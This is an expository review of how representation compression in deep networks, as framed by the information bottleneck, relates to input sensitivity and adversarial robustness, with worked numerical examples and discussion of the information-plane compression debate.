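# Representation Compression and Input Sensitivity in Deep Networks: The Information Bottleneck and the Evidence on Robustness

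## Compression, sensitivity and the claim that connects them

Representation compression is a reduction in what a deep neural network's internal activations retain about its input. Input sensitivity is how far those activations, or the final output, move when the input changes slightly. Researchers have disagreed since the mid-2010s about how the two are related. Some expect a network that discards irrelevant detail to stay steady under small disturbances. Others expect discarding detail to leave the network dependent on a few input directions, along which a small, well-chosen change causes an error. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "compression", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

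### Representations and bits

A deep network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations. The activations of one chosen layer are the representation Z of the input X, and the later layers use Z to predict the label Y. In a photograph classifier, X is the list of pixel values, Z might be a few hundred numbers from a middle layer, and Y might be "dog".

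Entropy, H(X), measures uncertainty in bits; for n equally likely possibilities it is log₂ n. Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the number of bits by which that uncertainty drops for someone who learns Z, so I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left over. For example:

- Eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs: H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- Z records only the species, so four candidates remain: H(X|Z) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and I(X;Z) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

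If the label is the species, that one bit is all the classifier needs, and the two lost bits cost it nothing.

Processing cannot add information about its source. When each layer takes its input only from the layer before, the successive representations Z₁, Z₂, … satisfy

H(X) ≥ I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Z_L).

This is the data-processing inequality. Once Z holds only the species, no later layer can recover which of the four dogs was in the picture. The same reasoning covers the label Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) noted in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that no higher layer can recover information about Y that a lower layer has lost. The inequality compares layers within one fixed network, so it doesn't establish whether training lowers I(X;Z), which is much more contested.

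The definition is hard to apply to a real network. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same Z. If its activation function is also strictly increasing, distinct inputs almost always get distinct representations, however similar the inputs are. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that I(X;Z) is then infinite for continuous inputs and equal to H(X) for a finite data set, whatever the weights are. This holds even when the deeper layers have fewer neurons. To get a usable number, researchers add noise to the activations or sort them into bins, but the result then depends on the noise or bins they choose.

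Some researchers measure a substitute for mutual information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from its output, and scored the layer by the share of variance the decoder recovered. Among layers with filters wider than one pixel, seven of the nine networks scored close to 1.0 at the start and 0.1 to 0.4 at the final layer. In another, EfficientNet-B0, the score rose at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79. This rise does not violate the data-processing inequality, because each score refers to the layer's own input, not the original photograph. The score also depends on the choice of decoder, and Spiridonov et al. do not present it as an estimate of mutual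 information.

### Sensitivity, direction by direction

Mutual information has no notion of distance. It counts how well Z tells inputs apart and ignores whether neighbouring inputs end up near each other or far away. For that one needs the Jacobian of the representation, J, a matrix with one row per activation and one column per input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes as that coordinate changes. For a small change e to an input x,

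Z(x + e) ≈ Z(x) + Je.

For any matrix J, there is a set of mutually perpendicular input directions, and J stretches or shrinks a step along each one by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, which can be thought of as gains. Suppose there are two inputs and two activations, with gains of 3 and 0.1. A step of 0.01 in the first direction moves Z by 0.03, and the same step in the second moves it by 0.001, so a small circle of inputs becomes a thin ellipse.

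The largest singular value is the worst-case local sensitivity, which is, to a first approximation, the furthest a small input change can move Z per unit of its length. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) average this value over sample inputs and call the result maximum local sensitivity. They also use the product of the singular values, the factor by which a small volume grows or shrinks. In the example that product is 0.3, so the area falls by 70 per cent even though any small disturbance in the first direction triples.

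Average sensitivity can be low even when worst-case sensitivity is high. If small noise has equal strength in every input direction, its total variance after the layer is proportional to the sum of the squared gains. The average response over many directions can therefore be small despite one large gain. For example, a representation of a 784-pixel image might have a gain of 10 in one direction and zero in all the others. The worst-case response to a step of length one is then 10, but the typical (root-mean-square) response to a step of the same length in a random direction is 10/√784, or about 0.36. Testing this network with random noise would make it look very stable.

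A gap between average and worst case is normal, though, and does not by itself show that a network is fragile. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case with d random points in d dimensions, each in its own class. The optimal classifier tolerates random disturbances proportional to d and worst-case ones proportional to √d. A network that fits the points exactly tolerates random disturbances proportional to √d and worst-case ones of only constant size. The gap is a factor of √d in both, but the network is far more fragile in high dimensions, so it is more informative to compare the two classifiers' worst cases than their gaps.

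### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to cause an error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines it as the smallest change that switches the classifier's label, in contrast to random noise. Most experiments instead fix the size in advance. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define the attack as a search for the perturbation, no larger than a budget δ, that maximises the loss (the quantity that training is designed to reduce).

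The size of a perturbation is usually measured with one of two norms. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Adding 0.1 to each of 784 pixels gives an l-infinity size of 0.1 and an l2 size of 2.8, while changing one pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 in both. The first perturbation is smaller in the l-infinity norm but larger in the l2 norm, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

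The largest singular value identifies the l2 direction that moves Z the most only while the perturbation is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. A large movement of Z does not always produce an error, because the prediction changes only when Z crosses a decision boundary. Comparing the raw sensitivities of two networks can also be misleading, because multiplying every activation in a layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes every gain of Z ten times larger without changing any predictions.

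Robust accuracy avoids the problem of scale. It is the percentage of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Because a better attack might succeed where a weaker one failed, the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and the choice of attack matters a great deal:

- A single-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and shifts every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.
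- A multi-step attack, such as projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the result back within the budget whenever it leaves it.
- An ensemble attack, such as AutoAttack, runs several different attacks on each input and counts the input as robust only if all of them fail.

Adversarial training is a defence that trains the network on attacked inputs. At each training step, an attack, usually a multi-step one, perturbs the current batch to raise the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The procedure targets one norm and one perturbation budget, and it doesn't guarantee robustness under others.

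### What the claim is

The disputed claim is that when training or design lowers I(X;Z), worst-case sensitivity may rise along some input directions, even if average sensitivity falls, and robust accuracy may drop as a result. The definitions allow this. Consider a single pixel with 256 equally likely brightness levels, which carries 8 bits. A unit that outputs 0 for the darker half and 1 for the brighter half keeps 1 bit. Changing the brightness by one level has no effect on the output except between the two middle levels, where it moves the output from 0 to 1. That is 255 times as far as the same change would move a plain copy of the pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether trained networks behave like this, and whether an attacker can usually reach such a step within the budget, are empirical questions.

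The argument that compression should reduce sensitivity relies on Fisher information about the input, a matrix that describes how fast the distribution of Z changes in each input direction. *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) links low mutual information to low Fisher information, and low Fisher information to a distribution of Z that barely changes under a small perturbation. The paper presents this as an intuitive explanation, not a full proof. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) argued instead that a classifier deciding from a compressed version of its input can withstand large random noise but must be vulnerable to much smaller adversarial changes.

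These two arguments are about different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. The first concerns I(X;Z), while Xie and colleagues mean a drop in dimension, as when a classifier of handwritten digits goes from 784 pixels to 10 outputs. Ten real numbers can in principle carry all the information in the 784 pixels.

### Four meanings of compression

Evidence about one kind of compression does not automatically bear on another, and it takes only small examples to pull them apart.

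Information compression is a decrease in I(X;Z), as when a pixel goes from 8 bits to 1. The amount of compression depends on the network and on which inputs occur and how often.

Volume compression is the shrinking of a small region of inputs when the network maps it to representation space, as measured by the product of the Jacobian's singular values. A layer that halves each of 100 activations shrinks volume by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ but loses no information, because doubling the activations recovers the originals. If noise of a fixed size follows the layer, the halving does lose information, because the noise then hides smaller differences between activations. Chen and colleagues count both low volume and low maximum sensitivity as forms of compression. In their experiments both measures fell late in training, which is evidence that the two can fall together. But if compression includes low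 sensitivity by definition, experiments cannot test whether compression makes a network less sensitive.

Structural compressibility is a property of a network's weights, so one can compute it without giving the network any input. Barsbey and colleagues call a list of numbers compressible if one can keep the k largest, set the rest to zero, and lose only a small fraction of the total. They apply this to the sizes of a layer's neurons and to the singular values of its weight matrix. With singular values of 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.1, keeping the top two discards 0.2 out of 15.2, or 1.3 per cent. Barsbey and colleagues argue that such weights create a few highly sensitive directions, but the weights don't necessarily remove any information, because signals along the two weak directions still pass through at a gain of 0.1 unless someone sets those singular values to zero.

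Feature compression is a classifier's reliance on only part of the input evidence that separates the classes. Suppose that every pixel is 0 in one class of 100-pixel images and 1 in the other. If a classifier sums all the pixels and compares the total with 50, changing its answer takes a perturbation with an l2 norm of 5. If it compares a single pixel with 0.5, a norm of 0.5 is enough. Both classify every clean image correctly, and they are equally robust under an l-infinity limit, since a shift of 0.5 per pixel defeats either. The second classifier's representation could still hold all 100 pixels, with only the last layer ignoring 99 of them, so measuring I(X;Z) would not reveal the weakness.

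## The information bottleneck and its argument for robustness

The expectation that compression makes a network robust grew out of the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for summarising one variable while keeping its information about another. The method does not model an attacker. Using it to argue for robustness requires linking mutual information to input sensitivity, and that link is the weak part of the argument.

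### The objective

The standard theory of lossy compression leaves the user to decide which distortions matter. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) instead use a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant. If X is a speech recording and Y is its transcript, a good summary Z of X keeps the words and can drop everything else, which is most of the signal.

The task is then to find a rule p(z|x), possibly a random one, that minimises

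L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes the information Z keeps about the input, and the second rewards the information it keeps about the label. Keeping up to β extra bits about the input is worthwhile if it gains one more bit about the label. At β = 0, the best Z is a constant, and as β grows without limit, Z can become arbitrarily detailed.

A very small data set shows how this works. Let X be −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let the label Y be its sign. Then H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit, and three obvious choices of Z give:

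- Z is constant: L = 0.
- Z is the sign of X: L = 1 − β.
- Z is a full copy of X: L = 2 − β.

The best representation is the constant when β is below 1 and the sign when β is above 1. The full copy always uses one more bit than the sign but adds no information about the label.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best rule. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p || q), which is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best rule satisfies

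p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β KL(p(y|x) || p(y|z))).

So two inputs tend to share a code when their label probabilities are similar, however far apart they are in input space. In the example, −3 and −1 share a code because both are negative, not because they are close together.

There is also no deep reason to measure cost in mutual information. According to a review, *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), the original choice seems to have been based on intuition and was connected to a well-defined coding problem only later.

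### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z). In the four-point example, a full copy of X is sufficient but not minimal, while the sign is both.

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, and that this motivated the bottleneck. If two photographs have even slightly different label probabilities, merging them loses a little information about Y, so a strictly sufficient Z might have to keep almost every photograph distinct. The bottleneck instead allows a small loss of information about Y, and β sets how heavily that loss is penalized.

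Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this to deep networks in 2015. They proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about the layer before it, and they compared moving up through the layers to lowering β step by step. They argued that compression helps generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside the training set. If Z takes K distinct values and there are n training examples, the information about Y measured on the training set can overstate the true value by order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes. Since K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z), each extra bit kept about the input doubles this error term.

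Their conclusion that compression is necessary for generalisation is too strong, because the bound is a worst case. A network that keeps many bits loses the guarantee but may still generalise well. The bound also does not cover perturbed inputs.

### From compression to robustness

According to the robustness argument, discarding irrelevant detail leaves an attacker fewer properties of the input to exploit. Suppose a speech recogniser's representation, Z, keeps the words and discards the speaker's pitch. A change in pitch then leaves Z unchanged, and because the later layers receive only Z, the output can't change either.

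Actual perturbations don't come sorted into relevant and irrelevant parts, so the argument needs a measure of how much Z responds to any small change. Assume that Z is random given x, for example because the network adds noise to its activations. The Fisher information about the input is the matrix

F(x) = E[s sᵀ], with s = ∇ₓ log p(z|x),

where the average runs over z drawn from p(z|x). The vector s gives the rate at which the log-probability of the observed z changes with each input coordinate. For a small input change d, and with natural logarithms,

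KL(p(z|x) || p(z|x+d)) ≈ ½ dᵀF(x)d.

This follows from expanding log p(z|x+d) around x. The first-order term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, and the average of the second-order term gives the quadratic form on the right. If Fisher information is low in every direction, no small perturbation can shift the distribution of Z much.

For a network that computes g(x) and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each activation, F is JᵀJ/σ², where J is the Jacobian of g. The two-input network from the previous section has gains of 3 and 0.1, so with noise of variance 1, the eigenvalues of F are 9 and 0.01. A step of length 0.1 in the first direction gives a divergence of 0.045, and the same step in the second gives 0.00005.

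Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, state the expansion with the trace of F, the sum of its eigenvalues, instead of the quadratic form. The two agree when the input has one coordinate, but with more coordinates the trace gives only an upper bound. In the example, it gives about 0.045 for both directions, which is about 900 times too high for the second. An upper bound is enough to guarantee robustness, but the trace doesn't show which direction is sensitive.

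What remains is to get from a stable Z to a stable prediction, and here the mathematics is sound. Pensia and colleagues prove that the output's Fisher information about the input cannot exceed that of Z. They also consider a classifier that draws many samples of Z and takes a majority vote. Define its margin as the winning class's share of the vote minus the runner-up's. For any threshold η, and up to higher-order terms,

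P(no change of l2 size up to ε alters the prediction) ≥ P(margin > √η) − ε²Φ/η,

where Φ is the trace of F averaged over the inputs. Suppose that Φ = 4, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.25, and that 95 per cent of inputs have a margin above 0.5. The last term is then 0.16, so at least 79 per cent of inputs keep their prediction under every perturbation within the budget.

Low Fisher information therefore gives robustness, given enough smoothness. However, the bottleneck penalises the mutual information I(X;Z), so the argument also needs low I(X;Z) to imply low Fisher information.

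### Which way the inequalities run

The appendix to *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness* supplies this link. The idea is that if Fisher information is high, one can estimate x precisely from z, and a precise estimate carries many bits. For a one-dimensional input, suppose there is an unbiased estimator of x whose variance is 1/F(x), the lowest that statistics permits. A Gaussian has the most entropy for a given variance, so the uncertainty in the estimate is at most ½ log(2πe/F(x)). If the estimator's entropy also approaches that of X, it follows that

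I(X;Z) ≥ ½ E[log F(X)] + c,

where c does not depend on the network. A limit on I(X;Z) would then limit the right-hand side too.

This inequality has the direction the robustness argument needs, but it limits only the average of log F. If F is 10,000 for half of the inputs and 0.0001 for the other half, the average of log F is zero, the same as if F were 1 everywhere, yet the average of F is about 5,000. A network can therefore satisfy the inequality and still be extremely sensitive at some inputs, as long as it is almost completely insensitive at others.

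A soft threshold behaves in just this way. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Z be a single random bit that equals 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). One bit can never carry more than one bit of information, however steep the step. Using the formula that Pensia and colleagues derive for such a unit, F(x) = w² p(1 − p), where p is the probability that Z is 1, one gets:

| Steepness w | I(X;Z), bits | Largest F | Average F | Average of log F |
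|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 25 | 5 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2,500 | 50 | −40.8 |

Making the step ten times steeper multiplies average Fisher information by ten, while the average of its logarithm falls sharply and mutual information stays below one bit. The lemma doesn't formally apply here, because x can't be estimated without bias from one bit. This is a weakness of the lemma, since such an estimator is least likely to exist when the representation is heavily compressed.

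The direction of the inequality is in doubt. *Guess First* adapts it from a 1998 result of Brunel and Nadal on neural coding, which researchers had generally taken to show that Fisher information is a lower bound on mutual information. Wei and Stocker (2016), in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and Efficient coding*, find that Fisher information is an upper bound when noise is small, and recommend treating it as an approximation. If the Fisher term is larger than the mutual information, then low mutual information does not bound the Fisher term from above.

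*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) analyses a single noisy coding unit in the limit of small noise. Non-Gaussian noise multiplies the unit's Fisher information by a factor greater than one, but this factor does not affect the unit's information about the category. Two units can therefore be equally informative about the category and have different Fisher information.

Pensia and colleagues prove the converse of what the argument needs. With p input coordinates and a constant J(X) that depends only on the distribution of the inputs, they show that

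I(X;Z) ≤ H(X) − (p/2) log(2πep / (Φ + J(X))).

Lowering Φ lowers the upper bound on I(X;Z). A representation that is robust in the Fisher sense must therefore also be compressed, but compression doesn't guarantee robustness. This is presumably why they add Φ to the bottleneck objective as a separate penalty instead of relying on compression to lower it. In one version, for jointly Gaussian data with equal input variance in every direction, the optimal features have zero gain in any direction whose squared covariance with the label is below the penalty's weight.

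One theorem does bound sensitivity by mutual information, though not by the mutual information used in the bottleneck. In *Fisher Information and Mutual Information Constraints*, Barnes and Özgür (2021) study how well a parameter can be estimated from processed samples. When the samples are the parameter plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², they show that the trace of the Fisher information is at most 2/σ² times the mutual information, in nats, between the samples and the processed output (one bit is 0.69 nats). The paper is not about neural networks, but one can treat a clean input as the parameter, a noisy copy of it as the sample, and Z as the processed output. The bound then uses the mutual information between Z and the noisy copy, with the clean input held fixed.

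With σ = 0.1, a Z that contains 0.01 nats of information about the noise around an input has a Fisher trace of at most 2 at that input. For an input exactly on a hard threshold, Z contains one bit of information about the noise, and the bound rises to 139 (the true value is about 64). So a limit on information restricts sensitivity if it holds around each input separately. The bottleneck limits information across the whole data set, and a network can meet that limit while being very sensitive around particular inputs.

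### Equal information, unequal robustness

The four inputs from the earlier example are −3, −1, 1 and 3, labelled by sign. Two networks each output one bit, which is 1 if the input exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0 in one network and 0.99 in the other.

| | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| I(Z;Y) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Change that flips the input 1 | just over 1 | just over 0.01 |
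| Change that flips the input −1 | just over 1 | just over 1.99 |
| Accuracy when inputs can move by 0.5 | 100% | 75% |

Both representations are sufficient and minimal, and L = 1 − β for both. But the second network misclassifies the input 1 after a change about a hundred times smaller than the change that makes the first network misclassify it.

The argument from irrelevant detail fails here. The irrelevant detail is whether a positive input is 1 or 3, and both networks discard it, so replacing 1 with 3 changes nothing. But an attacker can move the input to 0.98, which never occurs in the data. Mutual information is computed on the data distribution, which gives zero probability to the interval between −1 and 1, so the objective gives every threshold in that interval the same score.

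Measuring Fisher information at the four data points wouldn't reveal the problem either. It is zero at all of them for both networks, because a small enough step never changes Z. For the input 1, the local expansion is correct up to a step of 0.01, and then Z jumps. Pensia and colleagues' guarantee excludes such jumps by requiring p(z|x) to vary smoothly with the input.

In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) want a representation to be informative about the label, compressed, easy to read with a simple decision rule, and robust. The bottleneck objective addresses the first two properties. It does not depend on how the values of Z are arranged, because any one-to-one relabelling leaves both mutual information terms unchanged. A representation that puts the two classes in separate clusters can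 therefore score the same as one that interleaves them.

Amjad and Geiger's examples include a pair of networks that agree on all the data but differ between data points, much like the two thresholds. In another example, the inputs have two coordinates. One class lies in a thin strip along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 0.5, and the other in a thin strip along the vertical axis, from 0.5 to 1. One network adds the coordinates and compares the sum with 0.5, while the other compares the vertical coordinate alone with 0.25. Amjad and Geiger give both networks the same objective value. If an input of the second class moves from (0, 0.55) to (0, 0.45), the network that adds the coordinates misclassifies it, but the other does not.

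The objective is also hard to optimise. It can be infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, and on a finite data set it is piecewise constant. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.99 does not change L, so there is no gradient to move the threshold back.

Amjad and Geiger discuss four remedies:

- Compute the information terms on the predicted class instead of the raw activations. This keeps the objective finite and favours simple decision rules, but does not improve robustness.
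- Treat the outputs as class probabilities. This also gives usable gradients.
- Add noise to the representation, so that Z is random given x.
- Replace the mutual information terms with better-behaved quantities, for example by rounding the activations or adding noise to them only when computing the objective.

Of these, they say only added noise directly encourages robustness. They argue that earlier successes with bottleneck training, including the variational bottleneck (a trainable version with a noisy layer), came at least partly from such changes and not from the original objective.

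The effect of noise depends on where it is added. Noise added to Z after the threshold leaves the two networks in the table with identical distributions of Z at every data point, and hence identical scores. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is instead added to the input before the threshold, the network with its threshold at 0 is almost unaffected. The other gets the input 1 wrong 46 per cent of the time, its I(Z;Y) falls from 1 bit to 0.57, and its I(X;Z) falls to 0.71. Its L is then 0.71 − 0.57β, against 1 − β for the robust network, so the robust network scores better for every β above about 0.67. Input noise separates the two networks because it makes the objective depend on what each network does near the data points as well as at them.

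### When the input determines the label

In the four-point example, each input has exactly one correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, argue that many, if not most, real classification problems share this property, and identify three difficulties that follow from it.

The most serious problem is that when X determines Y, varying β doesn't produce a range of more and less compressed representations. I(Z;Y) can exceed neither I(X;Z) nor H(Y), and a copy of the label reaches both limits at once. In the convention used here, that copy is optimal for every finite β above 1, and a constant is optimal for every β below 1.

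If a network classifies every data point correctly, its predicted label matches the true label on the data and is therefore already an optimal bottleneck representation. This holds whether the network resists large perturbations or is fooled by tiny ones, so an optimal bottleneck representation does not guarantee robustness.

Optimal representations can also be useless as summaries. Let Z be the correct label with probability α and a fixed symbol otherwise. Varying α from 0 to 1 gives the best possible trade-off at every level of compression below H(Y), even though Z compresses by discarding the input at random. A useful summary might merge border collies with golden retrievers and keep both separate from teapots, but the objective scores such a grouping no higher than random discarding.

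The remaining difficulty is that the layers of a network that makes no errors can't trade label information for compression, as they would if moving up the network were like lowering β. Every layer must contain all the information about the label, since no later layer could restore it. Deeper layers can still discard more information about the input.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-unit bottleneck. When they varied the weight on compression in the standard objective, they found only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one that kept about 8 nats, one with a compact cluster for each digit, and one in which everything collapsed to a single cluster. The collapse came at a weight of about 0.45, rather than the 1 predicted by the theory, which they attributed to the practicalities of training.

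Kolchinsky and colleagues' fix is to penalise the square of I(X;Z). This produced intermediate solutions, with six clusters at one setting and three at another, but the groupings had no evident meaning. One run with three clusters put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another, and the other eight digits in the third, and repeated runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. All three difficulties persist in approximate form when the labels are slightly noisy. Kolchinsky and colleagues allow that one may still want to control compression for robustness, in which case they recommend an objective that can reach different levels of compression, such as the squared one.

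## Whether ordinary training compresses information about the input

Ordinary training reduces prediction error, and its loss has no term for I(X;Z). The bottleneck can explain how standard networks behave, including on perturbed inputs, only if training compresses the representation without such a term. Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether it does, and much of the argument is about how to measure I(X;Z).

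### Two phases in the information plane

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that standard training compresses information about the input. They plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis, and tracked the points during training.

They chose a problem with few enough possible inputs to enumerate. Each input was 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, and each label was yes or no. The network had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2. Its activation function was tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. They trained it without explicit regularisation, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. To get finite values of mutual information, they divided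 tanh's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin in which each activation fell.

Across 50 networks with different random starting weights, training seemed to have two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting. But when they trained networks on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label during this phase.

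They attributed compression to the randomness of the training method. At about epoch 350, the average gradient became small compared with its fluctuations from batch to batch, and from then on the weights mostly moved at random. They argued that this random movement maximises H(X|Z), and so minimises I(X;Z), as far as a low training error allows. On MNIST they checked only the gradients, found the same change, and took it as enough to expect compression.

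### What a binned estimate measures

Because this tanh network is deterministic and has a finite set of inputs, its true I(X;Z) stays at 12 bits in every layer throughout training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) recalculated the curves with different bin sizes and found that they approached this constant value as the bins shrank. The fall in estimated I(X;Z) that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted therefore came from a change in where the activations lay relative to the bins.

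Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explained the effect using a single unit. The unit computes tanh(wx), where w is a weight and the input x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The input determines the bin, so the binned information equals the entropy of the bin. The table gives this entropy for the tanh unit with 30 bins between −1 and 1, and for a ReLU unit with bins of the same width.

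| Weight w | tanh unit, bits | ReLU unit, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, the tanh activations cluster near zero and occupy few bins. At w = 1, they spread almost evenly over all 30. With a large weight, nearly all of them saturate and land in one of the two end bins, so the measured information is close to one bit. In a network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones, the measured information therefore rises and then falls.

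In exact arithmetic, the tanh unit loses no information, because inverting tanh and dividing by w recovers the input. In practice, a computer rounds tanh to exactly 1 for arguments above about 19, so very strong saturation does lose information. The ReLU unit discards information by mapping every negative input to zero, yet its estimated information keeps rising.

Some researchers add imaginary noise to the activations instead of binning them, which makes the estimate depend on scale. Take a linear layer with gains of 3 and 0.1, independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and added noise of variance 1. Then

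I(X; Z + noise) = ½ log₂(1 + 3²) + ½ log₂(1 + 0.1²) = 1.67 bits.

Dividing both activations by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same but lowers the estimate to 0.06 bits. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that all compute the same function and generalise identically but have different estimated information.

The binned estimate also depends on the width of the layer. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes a network in which a two-neuron layer feeds a 12-neuron layer. The estimate was higher in the wider layer throughout training, although by the data-processing inequality the true value cannot rise from one layer to the next. Geiger concludes that estimates from different methods are not comparable, even when their plots have the same axis labels.

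### Changing the activation function and the training method

Saxe and colleagues tested whether the two phases also occur with other activation functions. They first reproduced the original result using the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, using 100 bins across the range of activity, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. On MNIST, with a noise-based estimator, the tanh network again compressed information about the input, but the ReLU network did so only in its final layer, which used sigmoid units that saturate at both ends.

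The randomness of training had little effect on whether networks compressed. When Saxe and colleagues computed each step from the whole training set, which removes the batch-to-batch noise, tanh networks still compressed and ReLU networks still did not. The change in the gradients appeared in all of them. Saxe and colleagues also point out a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering makes the weights vary widely across possible training runs, but this does not imply a high H(X|Z), which is uncertainty about the input within one run.

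Compression did not go together with generalisation either. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks that did not compress, and some generalised well while others overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the patterns compressed strongly but still overfitted.

In another experiment, they gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the label and 70 were pure noise. The total estimated information about the input rose during training, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell while the network was learning from the other 30. So a network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, which is the benefit of compression that the robustness argument relies on, without any fall in the total. With the noise level fixed, a fall in the estimate for those 70 inputs also means that the layer responds less to them. However, the layer has become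 more responsive to the other 30, which an attacker can still perturb.

ReLU networks sometimes compress. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used estimators that adjust to the activations at each epoch. In Geiger's account of their results, whether a ReLU network compressed depended on its random starting weights, and there was no compression on average. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced compression. Geiger suggests that weight decay can leave many ReLU units stuck at zero, which would affect the estimate in much the same way as saturation.

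Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Geiger interprets most of the estimators as responding to geometry, with the estimate falling when a layer's activations move closer together or form tight clusters. In the doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2021) still maintained that training has a fast fitting phase and a slow compression phase.

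### Networks in which the information is finite

The measurement problem goes away if the network is noisy. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden activation, both in training and in use, so that I(X;Z) is finite and describes the network as it runs. To check that such networks resemble ordinary ones, they trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. The noiseless network made about 50 errors on the validation set, compared with 51 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and about 2,200 at 0.5. At low noise, the internal representations were also similar to those of the noiseless network, so Goldfeld and Polyanskiy treat slightly noisy networks as a reasonable stand-in for deterministic ones.

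In a noisy network, I(X;Z) is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one tanh neuron that receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and must separate 3 from the rest, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. If the weight is 0.5 and the bias is zero, the four outputs are about −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91. The noise is almost never large enough to make one look like another, so I(X;Z) is 2 bits. If the weight is 5 and the bias is −10, the first three outputs all lie within 0.0001 of −1. The noise hides the differences between them, so I(X;Z) drops to 0.81 bits.

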